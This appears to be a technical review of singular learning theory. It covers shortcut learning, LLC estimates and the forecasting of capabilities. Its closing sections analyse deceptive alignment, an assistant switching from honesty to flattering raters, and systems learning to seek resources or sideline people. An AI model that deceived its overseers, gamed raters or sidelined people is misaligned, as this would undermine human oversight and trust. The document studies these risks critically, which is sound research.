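A loss of 1 nat means that the shortcut gives the correct answer a probability of 0.37 whenever it fails. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, a learner that adjusts its confidence would do best with a confidence of 0.99, which gives a loss of 4.6 nats on each failure. The average loss is then 0.056 nats, and the switch comes near n = 1,300. If the shortcut fails on only 0.01 per cent of examples, the switch comes near n = 114,000. The timing therefore depends on how confident the shortcut is,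 but rare exceptions still delay the switch greatly.

### When more data favours a less robust rule

A larger dataset can also lead a learner away from the intended rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare rules by the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the training labels given the rule. The first number is fixed, while the second grows in proportion to the number of examples. This sum resembles the free energy formula, except that its complexity penalty doesn't grow with log n.

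They consider data from several environments, such as bird pictures taken in different places. A shortcut has a short description but is inaccurate. The robust rule, which uses features of the bird itself, takes longer to describe and predicts better. A third rule also identifies each picture's environment and uses whatever correlations hold there. It has the longest description and is the most accurate on the training distribution, but it may fail in a new environment.

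Suppose the robust rule takes 100 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.1 bits per example. Beyond 1,000 examples, it gives a shorter total description than the shortcut. If the third rule takes another 2,000 bits and saves another 0.02 bits per example, it gives the shortest total beyond 100,000 examples. The learner therefore uses the robust rule only between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

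To test this, Marty and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits that let them control each kind of cue. The network classifies each digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the answer, its colour is correlated with the answer to a degree that depends on the environment, and a small pattern at the edge of the image identifies the environment. Each environment has its own set of random patterns, and a larger set makes this cue more complex. They report that the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order the compression account predicts.

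More varied environments help with the first switch because they make the shortcut less accurate, so the network adopts the robust rule at a smaller sample size. Limiting the amount of data can help with the second switch.

### The mouse and the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues studied a shortcut in an agent that learns from rewards. A mouse moves around a room of 11 by 11 cells and receives a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. The cheese appears in a random cell with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the top-left corner otherwise. Reaching it in T steps earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. A convolutional network sees the whole room and chooses each move. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so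 Elliott and colleagues could calculate the agent's regret exactly.

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training typically passed through three stages, each with its own policy. They chose these settings because the largest share of runs showed both transitions there. They trained 25 agents from different random seeds and estimated the LLC at several points in each stage:

| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
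|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| To the cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell quickly at each transition while the LLC rose, producing the opposing staircases that the theory predicts. The LLC then declined gradually during the second half of the last stage in every run, although the policy hardly changed. The overall size of the weights grew throughout training, so shrinking weights can't explain the decline. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was moving the network toward simpler ways to represent the same policy.

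They also checked whether the LLC simply tracks regret. If it did, it would rise by the same amount for each unit of regret removed. In the 23 runs where they detected all three policies, that amount differed clearly between the two transitions (p = 0.0001).

The layout of the room implies that, at these settings, the move to the corner policy lowers regret by about 0.14 and the move to the cheese policy lowers it by about 0.37. Using the mean LLCs, that is 0.0014 per unit of λ for the first transition and 0.0018 for the second. The slope condition for posterior switches requires the second figure to be smaller. So if the constants are equal, the corner policy never leads, and the posterior should go straight from "up or left" to the cheese policy.

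The formula puts that direct switch near n = 5,000 episodes, fewer than the 9,600 the agents play in parallel for a single training step. Yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse was still heading for the corner at step 2,000. The formula treats one unit of regret as one nat by convention, and another choice would move the switch but wouldn't change which transition is steeper. The LLC estimates also have large errors. Still, these figures suggest that the agents stayed with the corner policy because gradient descent was slow to leave it, not because the posterior favored it.

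### How mixing and discounting change the outcome

If α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner and the mouse learns to go there, even if someone later puts the cheese elsewhere. If α = 1, the corner is no better than any other cell and the policies that favour it don't appear. In between, the agent usually moves through the stages in order. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. All of them adopted "up or left" early. The number of steps from there to the corner policy closely followed the formula

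−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.5, this gives about 670 steps for γ = 0.97 and 1,670 for γ = 0.99. With γ close to 1, wasted moves reduce the return only slightly, so the agent gains less from a direct route to the corner. With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the agents learned the cheese policy without first learning the corner policy.

The effect of α is harder to explain. A higher α makes "up or left" worse relative to the corner policy, because a mouse that adjusts its route to pass through the cheese finds randomly placed cheese more often. The posterior should therefore switch sooner, but in the fitted formula each 0.1 increase in α delays the transition by about 69 steps.

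None of the twelve settings tests rare exceptions, since the cheese was in a random cell in at least 40 per cent of episodes. The data can't separate the policies only when α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner. For complexity to explain the agent's choice in that case, the corner policy must have a lower λ there than the cheese policy. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC with the cheese always in the corner, for agents trained on mixed data. The estimates often spiked or changed direction when an agent switched from the corner to the cheese, although both policies have zero regret there. But they varied too much within and between runs to rank the two policies.

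### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed an explanation for why a network might ignore a useful feature, and named it gradient starvation. The paper shows that when one feature is present in more examples than another, the network learns the frequent feature first, and this slows its learning of the rare one.

The mechanism depends on the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct class. Each example contributes to the gradient with a weight of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given an example a margin of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature than it did at a margin of zero.

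*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with points in a plane. The two classes formed interlocking curves, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the classes were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to some points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer made no difference.

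They also proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave like linear models during training. If two features overlap in the examples they affect, making the stronger feature stronger reduces how much the trained network uses the weaker one. The theorem describes the solution that minimizes the training loss plus weight decay, so the network relies on the strong feature because the training objective favours it, not because gradient descent got stuck in a poor solution. In the example with the curves, too, the network already had almost no loss left to remove. Both cases are closer to ambiguous data than to gradient descent failing to find a better solution.

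Starvation is much weaker if the shortcut sometimes fails. Suppose the shortcut gives 990 of 1,000 examples a margin of 5 and the other ten a margin of −5. The ten exceptions have a combined weight of 9.9 in the gradient, more than the combined weight of 6.6 for the other 990. The network may still respond by memorizing those ten examples instead of learning the intended rule.

### A shortcut that is less accurate

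*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger evidence that gradient descent can get stuck. It measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use the feature fully. In the simplest feature, one class has positive values and the other has negative values. In more complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands.

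In the first tests, every feature was perfectly predictive, and networks relied entirely on the simplest one. Shuffling its values reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect on it, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Four standard image classifiers were also tested on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy. In all these tests, the complex features were no more predictive than the simple one.

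Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature uninformative for 10 per cent of examples, which limited it to 95 per cent accuracy. The seven-band features still predicted every label correctly. Networks trained on this data reached between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new examples and still did not use the complex features. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and the result was the same. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent.

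Training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, well above what the simple feature allows, so the networks must have memorized most of the examples that feature misclassifies. After that, little loss remained to push them towards the better features.

But the control experiment doesn't fully establish that the networks were stuck. Removing the simple feature shows only that the data are enough to learn a seven-band rule when the alternative is guessing, not when the alternative is already 95 per cent accurate. A small ReLU network that computes a seven-band rule in 50 dimensions has a λ of at most about 150, compared with about 25 for the simple rule. With these values, and ignoring constants, the seven-band rule overtakes guessing near n = 1,600 but doesn't overtake the simple rule until about n = 17,600. Between those sample sizes, a Bayesian learner would also keep the simple rule,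 even though it is less accurate.

Longer training may make a network rely on fewer features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analysed two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, the neurons hardly affect one another, and the ones that come to matter point in a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons. For one family of datasets, they showed that this concentration becomes stronger late in training, under an assumption they checked by experiment. They concluded that features from the middle of training may be more useful on new kinds of data, and experiments with combined digits and photographs supported this.

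### Features that are easy to learn but not simpler

The feature that gradient descent learns most easily isn't always the one with the lowest λ. It may just be more frequent, as in the original account of gradient starvation, or have larger values in the input. Multiplying an input by ten and dividing its weights by ten leaves the network's output the same, so an input's scale doesn't affect λ, though it does affect how fast gradient descent learns to use that input.

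The best-known example of a shortcut in an agent may involve this kind of difference. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Their main suggestion was that a preference for simple solutions causes it. The mouse that goes to an empty corner after training with α = 0 is another example.

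Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks which goal a network learns when it imitates a perfect player. The coin is at the right-hand end in all but a small fraction of episodes. The problem is to find how likely a network trained from random starting weights is to move right when the coin is on the left.

A linear policy shows why the answer can depend on the input. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the policy move right when

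w₁ + k·w₂·c

is positive. The number k sets the scale of the coin input. If the coin is always to the right in training and both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps w₂ equal to k·w₁. When the coin is on the left, the score is then w₁(1 − k²). The agent follows the coin if k is above 1 and runs to the right if k is below 1. Each rule on its own uses one weight, so neither is simpler in this model.

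If the coin is sometimes on the left in training, this linear policy eventually learns to follow it for any positive k, because its loss has no poor solutions where gradient descent could get stuck. Rarer exceptions or a smaller k only slow this down. According to Levine, it is a theorem that a linear policy's outcome depends on how the input is encoded and not on the starting weights. The same is true in the usual theories of infinitely wide networks, under certain conditions. For ordinary networks the problem is unsolved, even with two hidden units and no exceptions.

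Changing the network can also change which feature it uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with digits and photographs using different activation functions. Networks with ReLU units relied mostly on the digits, while other activation functions could make networks rely more on the photographs. These networks were still less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on data where only the photographs were informative, and with enough training they again came to rely mainly on the simple features. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how well the architecture suits the data and isn't an inevitable effect of gradient descent. The result doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of ease of learning, because a new activation function changes both the λ of each solution and the path of training.

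### What would help

When the data fit both the shortcut and the intended rule, the most direct remedy is to add examples on which the two rules disagree, such as ducks on lawns or coins on the left. The number of these examples matters much more than the size of the dataset. A developer who can't obtain them can change the architecture or the encoding to make the intended rule the simpler one, but this requires knowing in advance what that rule depends on. Longer training, a larger sample of the same data or a stronger preference for simplicity may all make the network more likely to keep the shortcut.

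If the data already favour the intended rule but gradient descent doesn't find it, changing the training method makes more sense. Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages very large margins, so examples that the shortcut already handles keep contributing to the gradient. In their example, this led the network to learn a curved boundary again. A different optimizer can also change the outcome, as Muon did with marked digits. Standard methods for improving robustness aren't always enough. When Shah and colleagues combined several independently trained networks, or trained on deliberately altered inputs, the result still ignored every complex feature.

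These training methods can't replace the missing examples. If the coin is always on the right during training, a network may give equal weight to "move right" and "go to the coin", but nothing in its training favors the coin when the two conflict.

To find out which problem a network has, researchers could train a copy on additional examples that force it to use the intended rule, then continue training the copy on the original data alone. Varma and colleagues used a similar design to produce ungrokking. If the copy keeps the intended rule and has a lower loss than the original network on new data of the same kind as the original data, the original network was stuck at the shortcut. If the copy returns to the shortcut, the original data and training settings favour the shortcut. If the two networks have the same loss and the copy doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because gradient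 descent does little to move a network away from either solution.

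## Can complexity estimates forecast the order in which capabilities appear?

In the tests of the tradeoff so far, researchers knew the competing solutions before they applied the theory. Developers of language models have a harder problem, because they want to predict when a model will become able to translate, do arithmetic or write working code. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier training runs, already let them predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Biderman and colleagues call this a notable exception in a field that rarely makes claims about a model before training it. But the total loss doesn't show which capabilities a model has. The free energy formula ranks individual solutions, so in principle developers could use it to predict the order in which those solutions appear.

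### What a forecast needs

A forecast based on the formula needs four things:

| Needed | In a toy model | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate solutions, named in advance | A catalogue, perhaps incomplete | Lists of tasks, and patterns found after training |
| The loss that each one saves | Exact values | Rough estimates for patterns that one can count in the data |
| The λ that each one adds | Exact values for some solutions | Unknown |
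| A conversion from sample size to training steps, tokens and model size | None that works in general | None |

To fill in the first row, a forecaster would have to specify how the network will do arithmetic, not just that it will, because Murfet and Troiani show that two programs can compute the same function and still have different local geometry. Their upper limit on the λ of programs that correct their own errors suggests a way to fill in the third row, since it implies an upper limit on the critical sample size. So far such limits apply only to small Turing machines, which are idealized computers, and nobody has derived them for a transformer.

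A pattern's frequency multiplied by the loss it saves each time gives its effect on L, which makes the second row look easier. But capability tests usually ask for a long answer to a prompt, while L averages over ordinary text. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, say that their version of the theory isn't strong enough to cover capabilities tested this way. It also doesn't cover capabilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after a model's main training.

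The fourth row depends on what counts as an example. The theory assumes that examples are independent, but neighbouring words aren't. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window, the longest stretch of text the model can read at once, as one example. In the Pythia models a window has 2,048 tokens, so 54,500 examples would be about 112 million tokens. The loss saved must then be counted per window too, and a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 tokens occurs about twice per window.

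Converting examples into training steps is harder. In linear networks, components appear in the same order under the posterior and gradient descent but with different spacing, and for parities even the order can differ. Differences in model size also complicate forecasts, because a larger network has different solutions available and the same solution may have a different λ.

### Frequency against complexity

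For example, suppose all four were available for a model that can learn two rules that don't affect each other. The simple rule raises λ by 5 and reduces the loss by 1 nat on 1 example in 1,000, so it lowers L by 0.001. The complex rule raises λ by 50 and reduces the loss by 1 nat on 1 example in 10, so it lowers L by 0.1. The ratio of the increase in λ to the decrease in L is 5,000 for the simple rule and 500 for the complex one. Ignoring the constants, the complex rule enters the posterior near n = 4,170 and the simple one near n = 54,500. The complex rule appears with about a thirteenth as much data because it helps on a hundred times as many examples, which outweighs its tenfold greater complexity.

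| Rise in λ | Useful on 1 example in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 282 | 4,170 | 54,500 |
| 50 | 4,170 | 54,500 | 671,000 |

When the candidates are this far apart, a forecast of their order can be correct despite large errors in λ. If the simple rule's λ were twice the forecaster's estimate, the rule would appear near n = 117,000 instead of 54,500 and would still come second. For two capabilities with similar ratios, a small error in either λ could reverse the order.

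Real capabilities also share parts. Suppose capability A raises λ by 40 and lowers L by 0.01. Capability B reuses A's computation, adds a further 10 to λ and lowers L by another 0.1. If A were the only candidate, it would enter the posterior near n = 42,600. But a solution with both capabilities has a ratio of added λ to reduction in L of 50/0.11, or about 455, and enters near n = 3,740. The learner therefore acquires A and B together, and a forecast that omitted B would predict A at about eleven times the correct n.

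### LLC estimates in large models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, so estimating the LLC at all 154 of its training checkpoints would take about 540 hours.

The accuracy of the estimates is a bigger problem than the compute they require. In theory, the weight the sampler gives the data shouldn't affect the result, because the estimator corrects for it, but in practice it does. Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates with the standard weight, the only one with a theoretical justification. With the settings they chose, the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They call these values unrealistic and compare estimates only within a single model, using the same settings throughout its training.

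Since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, they looked for an independent check and chose compression. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Coarse rounding should do little harm if λ is low. For a model with d parameters and a tolerance of ε, their rough argument gives

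bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

The number of levels rose with the estimated LLC. Over a selected range of saved copies from each model, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Urdshals and colleagues left out copies after step 90,000 because training seemed unstable there.

The R² makes this support look stronger than it is, because both quantities increase during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves, so the step count might have predicted the number of levels nearly as well as the LLC did. The formula's absolute values also don't match the bits used in rounding. With a λ of 500, 6.9 billion parameters and ε = 0.5, it gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, whereas even rounding each weight separately to two levels takes one bit. The formula leaves out constants, and separate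 rounding compresses a model inefficiently, but the result gives no reason to trust the size of the estimates.

The shape of the LLC curve is another problem for forecasting. In the models with 160 million parameters or more, the estimate rose smoothly with training. Many small steps at different times could produce such a curve, but it doesn't show when any one of them happened. Subtracting one estimate from a later one doesn't isolate a capability either, because the difference includes everything else the model learned in between.

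### Measuring components separately

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, instead measured individual components of Pythia-1B at all 154 saved points in training. They chose a task with a known algorithm: predicting the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the circuit for this task by switching components off. This method doesn't use the LLC, so they could compare the circuit with the LLC measurements.

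Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moves far from the trained model, changing each weight by several times its typical size, which is enough to change the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples back strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the data. They therefore used only samples from a region where the predictions hardly changed. If the sampler behaved the same way for Urdshals and colleagues, their estimates describe a much wider region than the word "local" suggests.

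In the finished model, removing a component tended to change the predictions more if its LLC estimate was higher. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

Ji and colleagues followed the components through training by counting the directions in which each component's weights were constrained, the closest of their measures to λ. Changes in this count correlated with changes in a component's importance at 0.47 outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 within it. They explain that a component already in the circuit gains influence by becoming stronger in directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't add to the count. A measure like λ might therefore detect when a component forms but miss the later growth that makes a capability reliable.

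Total curvature did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 across all components, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Pairing each component's curvature with the importance of a typical component gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. A forecaster can't use a measure that rises and falls with the whole model to identify which capability is forming.

### Susceptibilities

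A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some pattern. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for small language models and describes one version as a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC. To estimate a susceptibility, the researcher samples many parameter settings near the trained one. For each setting, the researcher records two quantities, a measurement of the component and the model's loss on one token in its context minus the model's average loss. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these quantities.

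Suppose the measurement for an attention head is 1, 2 and 3 in three samples, and the excess loss on a token is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The covariance is −0.067, so the susceptibility is 0.067. More examples of this token in this context would shift the posterior towards the third sample, which has the lowest loss on the token, so the head's average measurement would rise.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the model's heads and found 510 interpretable clusters. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contains words such as "therefore" and "thus". Half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method for finding patterns in a network's activity. The clusters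 also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Clusters from a small trained model could therefore help with the first requirement by supplying candidate patterns for a larger model. But they are far from capabilities such as translation, and they don't show how much each pattern adds to λ. Gordon and colleagues also expect a model's response to a pattern to be close to zero until the model has developed some structure for it. So a susceptibility might detect a capability as it forms, but it would contain little information about one that hasn't begun to form.

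Researchers have also used susceptibilities to try to change what a model learns. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect a shift in the training data to a change in the model's structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to reward models (models that score other models' outputs), including one with 9 billion parameters. The approach is a form of linear response theory, which describes small changes around the current solution. A switch to another phase is a jump, so susceptibilities measured beforehand may not predict it.

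### Forecasting from frequency

The quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts the order of learning without λ. It treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, called quanta, and links the order in which the network learns them to how often each is useful. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the loss that remains after the network has learned K skills is roughly proportional to K^(−α). With α = 0.5, for example, the network must learn four times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. The loss can therefore follow a smooth scaling law even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

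Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to this account. They derive an approximate learning time for gradient descent:

time ∝ κ/p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is the skill's conditional complexity, which is the distance the weights must move divided by the progress that a typical relevant example produces. κ depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, computing x⁸ is much easier for a network that can already square a number.

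This ratio is gradient descent's counterpart to added λ divided by saved loss. If κ were proportional to λ, the complex rule in the made-up case would take a tenth as long to learn as the simple one. But κ includes the difficulty of finding a solution, which λ leaves out, so κ and λ can differ greatly for tasks such as parities.

Minniti and colleagues tested the prediction on 64 parity tasks that used the same number of input bits but differed in frequency. More frequent tasks were learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Each task's loss fell suddenly, but the combined loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the median task's loss. Michaud and colleagues had used similar tasks in 2023, and in 2024 Nam and colleagues derived scaling laws from skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

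In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues paired "parent" tasks with "child" tasks whose answers depend on the parent's answer. When child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the children before their parents, apparently without reusing the parent tasks. The tasks were the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on their complexity would have been wrong in one.

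The frequencies in these experiments are known before training, so anyone could have written down the predicted order in advance. Making such a prediction is much harder for natural text, because nobody has a complete list of the skills it requires, and the definition of κ uses gradients from the training run the forecaster is trying to predict.

### The order of skills in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the order in which capabilities appear. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points in training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 that combine simple ones, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold.

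The rankings agreed well, with rank correlations between pairs of models averaging 0.81 and ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. If the rankings behave like normally distributed measurements, a correlation of 0.81 means two models agree on the order of about four in five pairs of tasks. Copying came first, then many simple string operations, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. Combined tasks usually came after their parts. Models also learn shorter n-grams before longer ones, and this order is similarly stable across architectures.

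The agreement disappears when Liu and colleagues define learning as reaching a fraction of each model's best score. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises steadily over 100 billion tokens, to 100 per cent on one and 82 per cent on the other. Both tasks reach half their final accuracy at the same time, but the first passes 80 per cent after 80 billion tokens and the second after about 98 billion. A fixed threshold therefore measures both when a model learns a task and how well it eventually does it. Tasks that a model never learns also tie for last place in its ranking, so the correlation partly reflects models failing to learn the same tasks.

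Liu and colleagues also predicted the full accuracy curves of composite tasks. For each held-out task, they found other tasks that produced similar internal activity in the model and combined those tasks' curves to make the prediction. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This shows that related tasks develop together, but it isn't a forecast of a new capability, because they measured internal activity using only prompts that the model already answered correctly. They also excluded tasks on which accuracy hardly changed during training, which removed most of the tasks that the model never learned.

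Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that is closer to a real forecast. They fine-tune models that are still too weak to do a task and use the results to estimate when more capable models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. The method can be used for a capability that no available model has, but only if someone has already named the task and collected examples of it. It also doesn't explain why one capability comes before another.

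### Before training or afterwards

None of these works uses LLC estimates to predict, before training, which capability a language model will acquire next. Ji and colleagues compared their measures with a circuit they had already identified in a finished model. Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC with compressibility at points in completed training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula for in-context strategies, which doesn't use λ, to networks they had already trained.

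Chen and colleagues' calculation of when the posterior would switch between polygons in the toy model of superposition is the closest thing to an advance prediction from λ. It applied to a Bayesian learner, however, and gradient descent never made the same switch.

Today, the most practical way to forecast the order in which a new language model will acquire skills is to use the order observed in a similar model. A correlation of 0.81 between existing models suggests that this would be right more often than not, although Liu and colleagues didn't register a forecast for a model before its training began. The method requires no theory of complexity, and it fails for capabilities that no earlier model has had, which matter most to a forecaster. An LLC-based forecast would be most valuable for those capabilities, but it would require a λ for a solution that nobody has yet seen.

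## Can complexity estimates forecast which goals and dispositions appear?

A disposition is a trained system's stable tendency to behave or pursue goals in a certain way across situations. Dispositions are harder to forecast than capabilities, partly because they are harder to observe. Researchers can test whether a model can multiply by giving it numbers to multiply. But an assistant that aims to help its users and one that aims only for good ratings may give the same answer to every question in training, so researchers can't distinguish them by asking more questions of the same kind. If researchers knew the loss and λ of each disposition, they could use the free energy formula to calculate which one the posterior favours at a given sample size.

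### How more data could change a disposition

If two dispositions have exactly the same loss on the training distribution, the posterior favours the simpler one more strongly as n grows, as it does with shortcuts. If their λ values differ by 5 and their constants are equal, the simpler one is 10²⁰ times as probable at n = 10,000 and 10³⁰ times as probable at n = 1 million.

The other case is a disposition that is more complex but has a slightly lower loss. Suppose people rate an assistant's answers and wrongly mark down an honest answer on 1 example in 1,000. An honest assistant incurs an extra loss of 1 nat on each of these examples. An assistant that predicts what the raters will approve of avoids this loss, but its model of the raters adds 500 to its λ. The switch to pleasing the raters comes when n/ln n reaches 500/0.001 = 500,000, which is near n = 7.9 million.

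The change in disposition would come with almost no warning. The honest disposition is ahead by about 5,900 nats at n = 1 million and still by nearly 900 at 7 million. The posterior share of the other disposition then climbs from 1 to 99 per cent over about 10,000 examples, roughly 0.1 per cent of the total. A developer who tested the system at 7 million examples would find it honest, and it would change soon afterwards with no change in the data distribution.

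These numbers are invented, and they describe a Bayesian learner. Gradient descent might make the same switch much later, gradually, or never. Developers also tend to enlarge the model along with the dataset, which changes the available solutions and their λs. Still, the example shows that even in the simplest version of the theory, good behaviour at a small scale doesn't rule out a later change.

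### Shaping goals through data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the tradeoff to AI alignment, the problem of making a system try to do what people want, in *You Are What You Eat*. They point out that most alignment methods shape the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples, or on people's preferences between answers, which affects the model's internal structure only indirectly. Two models that perform equally well in training can have different structures and behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that developers need to understand how data shape structure and how structure determines that behaviour.

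Their central case assumes that the training data correctly make the intended behaviour the unique solution with the lowest loss. Even then, a simpler, misaligned solution can hold most of the posterior below the critical sample size. They expect human values to be complex because these involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A rough rule that satisfies most of the training examples could need fewer effective parameters. They add that developers who prune a model or round its weights so that it runs on a phone also trade some accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

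More data helps in this case but does harm in the example with the raters. With enough data, the tradeoff favours whatever the loss rewards, including the raters' mistakes, whether the resulting dispositions are good or bad.

To extend the argument to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the solutions gradient descent favors change over training steps as those the posterior favors change with sample size. Their evidence is the in-context regression experiment of Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached ridge regression before memorizing. That experiment supports the predicted order but not the timing, and it did not test goals. The argument therefore shows that the theory allows a simple, misaligned solution, but it does not measure any real system.

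They also worry that a system could adopt common patterns in the world that developers don't want it to. For example, many goals are easier to achieve with more resources or influence, so a system could learn to seek these whatever its goal. It could also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and begin to sideline people without openly contradicting them. In the theory's terms, such patterns could enter the posterior early because they help on so many examples.

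Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they ran engines at higher pressures and temperatures. The comparison is a reason to want such a theory, but it isn't evidence that λ will be part of it.

### The argument that deception is simple

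An older argument uses simplicity to predict deceptive alignment, in which a system has a goal its developers didn't intend but behaves well in training because it expects them to modify it if it doesn't. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept in 2019. In *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, from 2022, Hubinger argued that a preference for simple solutions makes deceptive alignment likely.

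A network that sincerely pursues the intended goal has to contain that goal, or at least a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive network can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because these goals all give it the same reason to behave well in training. It has to reason from its goal to the good behaviour, but a capable network can already plan. Hubinger concluded that the deceptive network could be simpler.

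Hubinger's argument can be restated in terms of λ. Suppose the intended goal requires particular values in 40 directions in parameter space. In the deceptive network, the corresponding directions are free, because changing its goal doesn't change its behaviour in training, but the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour requires particular values in 10 other directions. If the loss is quadratic, each constrained direction adds 1/2 to λ, so the deceptive network's λ is lower by 15. At n = 10,000, that makes it 10⁶⁰ times as probable. The result depends on how many directions the intended goal and the deceptive reasoning each constrain, and Hubinger's argument includes neither number. If a pointer to the intended goal takes only 10 directions and the deceptive reasoning takes 40, the aligned network is 10⁶⁰ times as probable instead.

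The claim that the intended goal has a high λ is doubtful for a language model, which learns a great deal about what people want before it is trained as an assistant. The model could represent the goal as a pointer to that knowledge, and the pointer might have a low λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasize the complexity of human values, which is a good reason to expect a high λ for a full set of rules but a weaker reason to expect one for a pointer.

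The deceptive network's goal also has to leave its training behaviour completely unchanged. If different goals lead to slightly different answers, the loss rises slightly along directions where it was supposed to stay constant. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.001w² behaves as if λ were 1/4 until n is around a million, and after that as if λ were 1/2. Similarly, a goal that affects behaviour only a little would seem to add no complexity at small n but would add some at large n, so the advantage of deception would shrink. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the general problem that the theory assumes exact singularities in the limit of infinite data, and with finite data its errors could be very large for networks with many parameters.

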